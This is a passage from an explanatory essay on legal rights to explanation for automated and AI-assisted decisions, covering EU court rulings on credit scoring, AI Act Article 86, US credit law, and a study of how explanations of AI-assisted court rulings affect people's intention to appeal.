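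### Duties towards the person decided about

Applicants who receive an explanation may be better than officers at catching errors about their own circumstances, because they can check things that officers can't. Parents just back from leave, for example, would know that the reason "low income" was based on an unrepresentative year, which the officers in the earlier example overlooked. Catching the error helps only if applicants can get someone to reconsider the decision.

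On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what people can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment of her credit by Dun & Bradstreet.

The full judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, shows how misleading an explanation can be. Dun & Bradstreet told the woman that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that the profiling had rated her as not creditworthy. She had reason to be suspicious because a good score didn't fit with a refusal, but she might have accepted a plausible but false account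 of poor credit.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must therefore be faithful to how her data was processed, as well as understandable. A company can't meet this requirement with a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

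The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Under the judgment, people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, so a bank that mentioned only income might fall short if its model also used postcodes.

Applicants can't easily check whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving the woman the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement. It ruled that national law can't simply exempt trade secrets, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator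 could therefore discover that an explanation was false even if the applicant couldn't.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that it does not apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An applicant's right may therefore depend on how closely loan officers follow the model. The EU is still negotiating amendments to the GDPR, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

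The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people when someone else uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

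*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The law's wording may allow less. A bank could truthfully write that a model scored the application, an officer reviewed it, and the main reason for refusal was low income, without revealing that the applicant's postcode had lowered the score. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an explanation that could settle whether this is enough.

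It is also unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, and Article 86 is not among the postponed parts. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed until December 2027 or later most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't merely tell an applicant that her score was too low. A lender with a black-box model therefore needs a method for identifying the main reasons. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often rank a loan model's inputs differently, so two lenders acting in good faith could use the same model and give the same applicant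 different reasons.

All these rights are better suited to correcting individual errors than to exposing social bias, because a regulator or the bank can compare groups of applicants much more easily than one applicant can.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Explanations can also affect whether people contest a decision. Courts in the US, Taiwan and Malaysia already use AI in sentencing, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems*. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity reported an experiment on how people might react to an AI-assisted ruling. A ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes the results.

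The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court assisted by AI had ruled against them. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, people leaned slightly towards appealing, and they might act differently after a real ruling.

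The two kinds of explanation reduced the intention to appeal by similar amounts, 0.80 and 0.93 points. A general account of how an AI works usually doesn't show whether the ruling in a person's case is right. It could still justify accepting the ruling if it gave good evidence that the process rarely makes mistakes, because an appeal would then probably fail. If it only sounded reassuring, people would have no better reason to accept the ruling than before.

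ResponseSource reports that feeling respected was the strongest link between explanations and trust. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* describes theories in which the chance to contest a ruling matters both for correcting errors and for respecting the litigant's dignity. An honest explanation can show respect even to someone who loses, but a false one might make people feel just as respected while discouraging them from challenging a mistake.

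Whether acceptance is justified depends on which appeals people give up. In an invented example, a court makes 100 rulings against people, 80 right and 20 wrong. Two explanations each reduce appeals from 60 to 40.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rulings appealed (of 80) | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Wrong rulings appealed (of 20) | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| All appeals (of 100) | 60 | 40 | 40 |
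| Wrong rulings not appealed | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Explanation A helps people recognise when they have grounds to appeal, so they bring fewer hopeless appeals and more justified ones. Explanation B discourages everyone equally and leaves 12 wrong rulings unchallenged instead of eight. The two explanations would score the same in a survey that measured only the intention to appeal.

Researchers could tell them apart by giving participants rulings with known errors and comparing genuine explanations with empty ones. A court could ask independent reviewers to check a random sample of rulings that nobody had appealed. In the example, they would find errors in 10% of these rulings with explanation A and 20% with explanation B. The reviewers would need to work without seeing the AI's explanation, because it might persuade them too. They would also need to report the results for each social group. If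 the AI is wrong more often about one ethnic group, explanation B will leave more wrong rulings in place for that group, even if it discourages every group equally from appealing.
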